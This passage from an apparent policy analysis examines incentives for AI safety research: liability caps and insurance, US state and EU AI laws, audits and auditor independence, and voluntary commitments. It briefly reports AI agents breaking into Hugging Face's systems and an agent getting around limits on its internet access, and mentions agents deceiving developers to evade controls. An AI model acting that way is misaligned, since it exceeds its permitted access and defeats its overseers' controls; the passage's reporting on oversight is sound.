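The US liability system for nuclear power combines several of the proposed fixes. Each large plant carries about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor into a shared fund. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, several times the US cap.

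"Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses" defends a similar cap for AI developers. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make the company take more of the harm into account. This argument works for a start-up but not for the largest companies. Alphabet, for example, has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars by Trout's figures, so without a cap the $10 million project would save it the full $100 million on average. A $20 billion cap would cut that saving to $20 million. To avoid weakening the incentive, the cap would have to exceed the value of companies worth trillions of dollars, which is far more than any insurer could cover.

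The nuclear industry also shows how a mutual insurer can help companies police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They set up an institute to inspect plants, share good practice and grade each operator. Owners must belong to the institute to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout describes the result as unusually effective self-regulation.

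It is hard to say how much of this success came from insurance. Three Mile Island already had liability cover from a conventional insurer that monitored its clients, though nobody knows how many accidents that insurer had prevented. The mutual also covers damage to its members' own plants, which they would want to avoid anyway. A government regulator could take away their licences, and in one case the institute leaked damaging information to the regulator to force out an operator's top managers. The improvements were in how existing reactors were run, so this history offers little evidence about whether insurance would pay for inventing a safer kind.

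### AI insurance and the law so far

Most of the AI insurance on sale covers small and medium-sized accidents. Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo offer products for AI risks. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have also promised to cover some customers' legal costs in copyright lawsuits. According to Trout, insurance brokers expected existing business policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by late 2025, such as chatbots inventing facts. Those policies rarely mention AI, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

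Insurers have responded by adding exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Policies already tend to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion accident.

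The leading court cases also involve smaller harms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The company behind the model did not have to pay. In 2025, a US federal judge allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on when a chatbot counts as a defective product. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025.

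Copyright claims have cost AI developers more than safety claims have. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books. Unlike most safety claims, the case involved items that were easy to list, and the law already set damages for each book.

Legislators have taken different approaches. The European Union dropped a proposed AI liability law in 2025, but its new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted on its own. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. Other proposals would protect developers from some claims if they obtain a safety certificate.

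None of these measures requires developers to insure against a catastrophe. They give companies more reason to prevent harm to identifiable people, such as a teenager using a chatbot. They do much less to encourage research on loss of control.

### Proving the cause, and suing too late

Victims may be unable to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their loss. The $10 million project would prevent only 10% of the accidents that would otherwise happen. If a developer skips it and an accident happens, a court may agree that this was careless, but the victims would normally still have to show that the project would more likely than not have prevented the accident. With only a 10% chance that it would have, they would lose, and the $50 million incentive from negligence liability would disappear.

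Courts could instead award damages in proportion to that chance, as some do when a late diagnosis costs a patient a chance of recovery. Ten per cent of $100 billion is $10 billion, which is still more than the developer has, so the threat would be as strong as before. Another answer is strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm. That could be difficult if a criminal used the system or many companies' AI agents contributed. Trout thinks that, without major changes to the law, courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when AI agents interact.

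"Catastrophic Liability" argues that transparency protects responsible developers because it lets them show what precautions they took. The EU's new rules let courts presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Such rules would give developers a reason to keep good records and study their own failures.

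The other objection is that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, and nobody could sue if everyone died. Courts are also slow, even for ordinary harms. The Character.AI case took nearly two years from the boy's death to the settlement, which is longer than the most dangerous period in Gan's model of the race (18 months).

Defenders of liability reply that the threat of damages influences developers before any accident happens, and that insurance makes them pay in advance. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but he expects precautions against large, survivable accidents to also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that both have the same causes. Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on a similar link between near misses and catastrophes. Both arguments are weaker if the worst failures appear only in systems far more capable than those that cause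 the smaller accidents and near misses.

Trout has also proposed that governments charge developers premiums for disasters too large for private insurers, and spend the money on safety. In effect, this would be a tax on risk that developers would start paying before anything went wrong. Officials would have to estimate the risk without any past catastrophes to learn from. If they put the chance of the $100 billion accident at 1%, the $10 million project would cut the premium by $100 million. If they put it at 0.1%, the project would save $10 million, and the developer would only break even.

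## What have AI laws, audits and voluntary promises changed so far?

Nobody has shown that an AI law has moved money, staff or computing power into safety research. The largest shifts of 2026 followed accidents and public pressure, and most of the new laws had not yet taken effect. The fines in US state laws are also far smaller than the cost of a serious safety project. Where a state requires an audit, developers choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that has led to false reports in at least one other industry.

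### What developers can gain or lose

| Measure | In force | Most a developer can lose | What a developer can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | A lower fine if it made promises under the EU's code of practice |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Nothing |
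| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | The same as in New York | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | State's criteria for auditors due by January 2028 | Nothing | Evidence of care in a lawsuit |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Nothing | Goodwill |

The EU's AI Act has by far the largest fines. It covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires providers of the most powerful ones to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If the European Commission treated skipping the $10 million project as a breach, the developer would do the project as long as skipping it carried more than a 1.7% chance of the full fine. If the project also caused a delay that cost $20 million, the chance would have to be above 5%.

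The state laws are much weaker. The main duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same requirements and adds an annual audit.

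In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promised the $10 million project and then skipped it, the first penalty would be at most $1 million, so the developer would still save $9 million. Penalties would reach $10 million only with the fourth violation. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the original version, the first penalty alone could have cancelled the saving. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

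Both laws also let a developer withdraw a promise before breaking it. The developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Others can then criticize the change, but the developer pays no fine for it.

The laws may do more by making problems harder to hide. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the Illinois law also bars them from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If AI agents broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer might have to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer to evade its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

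### What an audit earns in California

California's SB 813 gives AI developers a reason to get an audit but does not require one. Under an early version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a developer's model had a safety certificate when someone was harmed, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), offers much weaker protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

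The value of that depends on how judges and juries respond. In the running example, the developer has a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it everything it owns, $5 billion, if a court found it careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit lowers the chance of such a finding from 60% to 40%. The audit would save the developer $10 million on average (0.2 × 0.01 × $5 billion). If the early version had lowered the chance to 10%, the saving would have been $25 million.

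The stronger reward would have given developers more reason to look for a lenient auditor, because the certificate would have protected them in court even if the audit was easy to pass. Once certified, they would also have had less reason to do more than the certificate required. The signed version weakens both the reward and the temptation to seek a lenient auditor. That seems reasonable for a state that has not yet worked out how to recognise a good auditor, though it may leave few developers interested in an audit.

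### The White House Accord and Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026, is even less demanding. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and sets no penalties. In Gan's model, it leaves the speed of the race unchanged. A company that ignored it would risk some embarrassment and perhaps the goodwill of the federal government, a large customer.

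A binding federal law is possible but unlikely soon. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November midterm elections. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans.

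Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to pass narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, which might get 70 or more votes in the Senate. He is less sure about whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. Congress could also fund AI oversight through the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, and they could produce useful information about incentives. Wiblin suggests asking, for example, how much compute AI companies are using to train their current models. Members could also ask about safety research, and the companies' staff would have to answer under oath.

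### What moved, and why

Two of the clearest changes at OpenAI followed incidents. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

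The two pauses may not have shifted any computing time to safety research. While capability research was paused, the computers could have sat idle, served customers or run safety experiments. OpenAI has not published how many hours went to each, so the effect on safety research is unclear.

Anthropic's recent changes are better evidence of a real transfer. The company has delayed its next model and moved about 150 technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring. That number is equal to about 40% of the 373 safety staff that outsiders had counted across four leading developers. The comparison is rough because that count may not have included security staff. Some of the 150 may also return to their old teams.

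No law required Anthropic to delay, and Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. But the company announced the delay after a summer of AI break-ins and an election in which, by Wiblin's estimate, AI was about the fourth or fifth largest reason for the voter backlash. It had also just sold shares to the public. Any of these could have influenced the decision, and so could its managers' concern about the risks.

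The laws could not have had much direct effect in 2026, when only California's SB 53 and the EU's rules were in force. New York's law had not taken effect, and Illinois does not require audits until 2028. Developers might have acted early to prepare for the new laws or to avoid stricter ones, but they have not said so.

Incidents also influence laws, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. When California's governor signed SB 813 in September, its sponsor mentioned that week's news that powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Wiblin believes that the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about extinction, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. A developer that adds safety staff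 after such an event but before the resulting law might be responding to either.

The frameworks probably changed less than they appear to have. According to New York's act, the major developers already published them voluntarily, though not all gave enough information. For those companies, the law mainly makes an existing practice compulsory. It could matter more at a developer such as xAI, which had only two or three safety staff by the same outside count. Someone there will have to assess new models, write reports and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of risks from internal use.

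That work may not be research. A company might meet the deadlines by hiring lawyers and test engineers, or by moving its few safety researchers off longer projects. Such a company would have a better compliance record but produce fewer new safety methods.

### The missing evidence

There appears to be no study of whether any AI law has changed how developers divide their money, staff or compute. The disclosures these laws require won't provide the data for one. New York and Illinois require developers to publish a model's release date, its languages and summaries of its risk assessments, but not how much of their budget, staff or compute goes to safety.

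A useful study would need quarterly figures on safety research from every large developer, starting before a law takes effect and using the same definition throughout. An outsider would have to check how developers classify their work. The study should count research separately from compliance work, since a law could increase one and reduce the other. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute covers a single week in July 2026, so it cannot show a trend.

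Even with good data, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group. The major developers all do business in New York and Illinois, so researchers cannot compare those under the laws with similar ones outside them. They could compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be only two or three of each. Events also come too close together. Between July and September 2026, developers faced a new law in Illinois, the Hugging Face break-in, the start of EU fines, SB 813 and the White House Accord. If safety's share of compute had doubled that autumn, researchers could not have told which of the five was responsible.

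Audits offer a better opportunity because they do not start in Illinois until 2028, which gives researchers a year to collect figures beforehand. Researchers could also ask developers to record the reason for each large transfer of staff while the people who made the decision still remember it.

### Do companies keep their promises?

Voluntary promises have a poor record. In the best-known failure, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to its safety team in 2023, but the team reportedly received only a small part of that amount. The pledge also excluded compute that OpenAI acquired later, so after three doublings of the company's compute, the promised amount would have been only 2.5% of the total.

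OpenAI did not publish regular figures on the team's compute, so outsiders could not check the pledge at the time, and the shortfall became public only when journalists reported it. A better promise would state the share, the date and the method of counting, and let an auditor publish the result every quarter. Even then, a fine on the scale of those in New York and Illinois would not have made much difference, because a fifth of a leading developer's compute is worth far more than $1 million.

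In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the race models, in which a developer loses more by stopping when its rivals are close behind. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it makes a pause depend on how close its competitors are.

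Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model although it said its lead was a few months at most. OpenAI also paused training in September without having specifically promised to. In these few cases, written promises were a poor guide to whether companies would slow down or press ahead. Companies seemed to respond more to current events, which helps safety when an incident alarms them but harms it when they feel threatened by a competitor.

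A broken promise can still be useful if critics and employees can cite it. It is less clear whether a government can make promises more reliable without discouraging companies from making them.

### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing companies only when they break safety commitments they chose to make. Its results come from a model with assumed parameters.

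Two teams race for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. If a team that skipped precautions wins, there is some chance that a disaster destroys everything it gained. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the value used in the main examples. There are then three ranges of danger:

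- If the chance of disaster is below 33%, both teams do better by skipping precautions, because the faster progress is worth the risk.
- If it is between 33% and 78%, both would be better off if they were careful, but each is tempted to skip precautions.
- If it is above 78%, teams choose to be careful without any rule.

The lower cutoff is the risk of disaster at which two unsafe teams earn about as much as two safe ones. Unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast but keep the prize only if there is no disaster. At a 33% risk, 0.67 × 1.5 is about 1, so the extra speed offsets the chance of losing the prize. Punishing all risk-taking helps in the middle range but does harm in the lowest one, and nobody may know which range a new technology is in.

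Han and colleagues therefore let teams agree in advance to take precautions. If a team signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution penalises it by slowing it down. In one setting, the penalty cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, compared with 1 for a careful team. Teams that refuse to sign can take risks openly without a penalty, but teams willing to sign take precautions only when their competitor signs too. Han and colleagues find that these agreements improve safety more than punishment alone in the middle range, without slowing useful progress in the lowest range.

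The lowest range is a poor guide to AI catastrophes because a disaster in the model harms only the team that took the risk. If the harm to the public were much larger than the prize, skipping precautions could be bad for society even with a 1% chance of disaster.

The state laws resemble this scheme because they fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. But in the model, a team that commits to safety gets the same commitment from its rival. The promises in a framework do not depend on what rivals promise, so a developer that writes a strict one may just fall behind. A $1 million fine also does not take away what a developer gained by cheating, whereas the model's penalty does so by slowing the cheater down.

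These differences give developers a reason to promise little. They have to publish a framework, but they largely choose what goes into it, and a strict framework carries more legal risk than a vague one because it is easier to break. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's law took effect, but its new policy cites competition, so the timing is not evidence that the law caused the change. States could reduce the problem by setting a minimum for what developers must promise. However, Laufer and colleagues showed that a weak minimum could make products less safe if it applied to only some of the companies involved.

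### Who should choose the auditor?

Audits could show whether companies keep their promises, but an auditor paid by the company it audits can be tempted to overlook problems, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for five more years if the developer is happy. A critical report could cost the auditor $10 million in future fees.

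A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, shows how serious this can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

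1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning, to check the auditors' work.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

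The factories' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers chose the factories at random, this is strong evidence that the new system caused the change. They introduced most of the system's four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed.

AI laws mostly use the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

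| System | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Is the audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Yes |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central pool | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The developer | The developer, at market rates whatever the result | No |
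| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, if it orders its own evaluation | The Commission | Only if it orders one |
| White House Accord | In effect the developer, since nothing binds it | In effect the developer | No |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings, but the developer can still consider the findings when deciding whether to rehire the auditor the next year.

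The Illinois audit also covers only whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. It doesn't assess whether the developer's models are safe. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. It must publish the report and a summary within 30 days, but may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. Publication is still useful because customers and journalists can notice if one developer's auditor finds far fewer problems than the others.

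California's AB 1405 regulates auditors more closely. From 2029, only people on a public register may sell audits required for compliance with the state's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work, and a company may not send someone to audit a developer if that person worked for the developer on the same systems in the previous year. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register.

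The risk of removal gives auditors a reason not to be lenient. Suppose the auditor in the example has five clients, each worth $10 million over five years. Covering up one client's problems protects $10 million but puts $50 million at risk. A purely selfish auditor would be honest if the chance of removal were above 20%. The chance is probably lower, since the state does not have to investigate every complaint and must first let auditors fix the problem.

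An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. AI companies pay very well, so an auditor who hopes to join one soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient. Restoring the longer ban would help, though it might discourage people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

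Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat system without a new source of money. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way, assign auditors at random and pay them itself. A second team could repeat part of each audit without warning. This would cost developers little more than hiring their own auditors.

The results would probably be less impressive than in Gujarat. A second inspector there could check an audit by measuring the same chimney, but two competent AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a safety test was adequate. Few people have the necessary skills, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three firms that already work for the same developers. Accurate reports alone may not change much. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, while an Illinois developer with a bad report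 risks a fine of $1 million to $3 million. Insurers or large customers might have more influence if they refused to deal with developers that failed an audit.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Critics argue that safety rules help the companies that can most easily afford them. Han and colleagues note the concern that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to compete and leaves a few large companies in control. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.025% for one earning $20 billion.

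Privacy law provides some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied how the EU's data protection rules affected more than 27,000 websites in 2018. In the week after the rules took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, such as those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose 17%. Most of the overall change disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising.

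Large companies can also help write the rules. SB 813 requires California to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they may recommend procedures their employers already follow, which would cost those employers nothing and force smaller rivals to change.

The usual reply is that the state laws exempt small companies from their most expensive duties. In New York and Illinois, only developers with revenue above $500 million need a framework, and only they face the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. A company cannot avoid these duties by splitting up, because the laws also count its affiliates' revenue. Training a frontier model also costs far more than an audit, so the price of computing power probably keeps out more competitors than these rules do.

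That reply is convincing for the present laws, but a revenue threshold leaves a safety gap. A new lab could raise billions of dollars and train a highly capable model while having almost no revenue. It would be exempt from audits even if its model was as dangerous as those of the largest companies. New York originally defined large developers by their use of computing power, which would have been a better way to catch such a lab, but the amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue.

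In some of the models discussed earlier, having fewer competitors could make the race safer. This is a poor reason to favour the largest companies, because they would gain more political influence over the rules and the public would depend more on their judgement. To reduce the burden on newcomers, a state could make audit fees rise with revenue and still apply the same safety requirements to every developer that trains a sufficiently powerful model.
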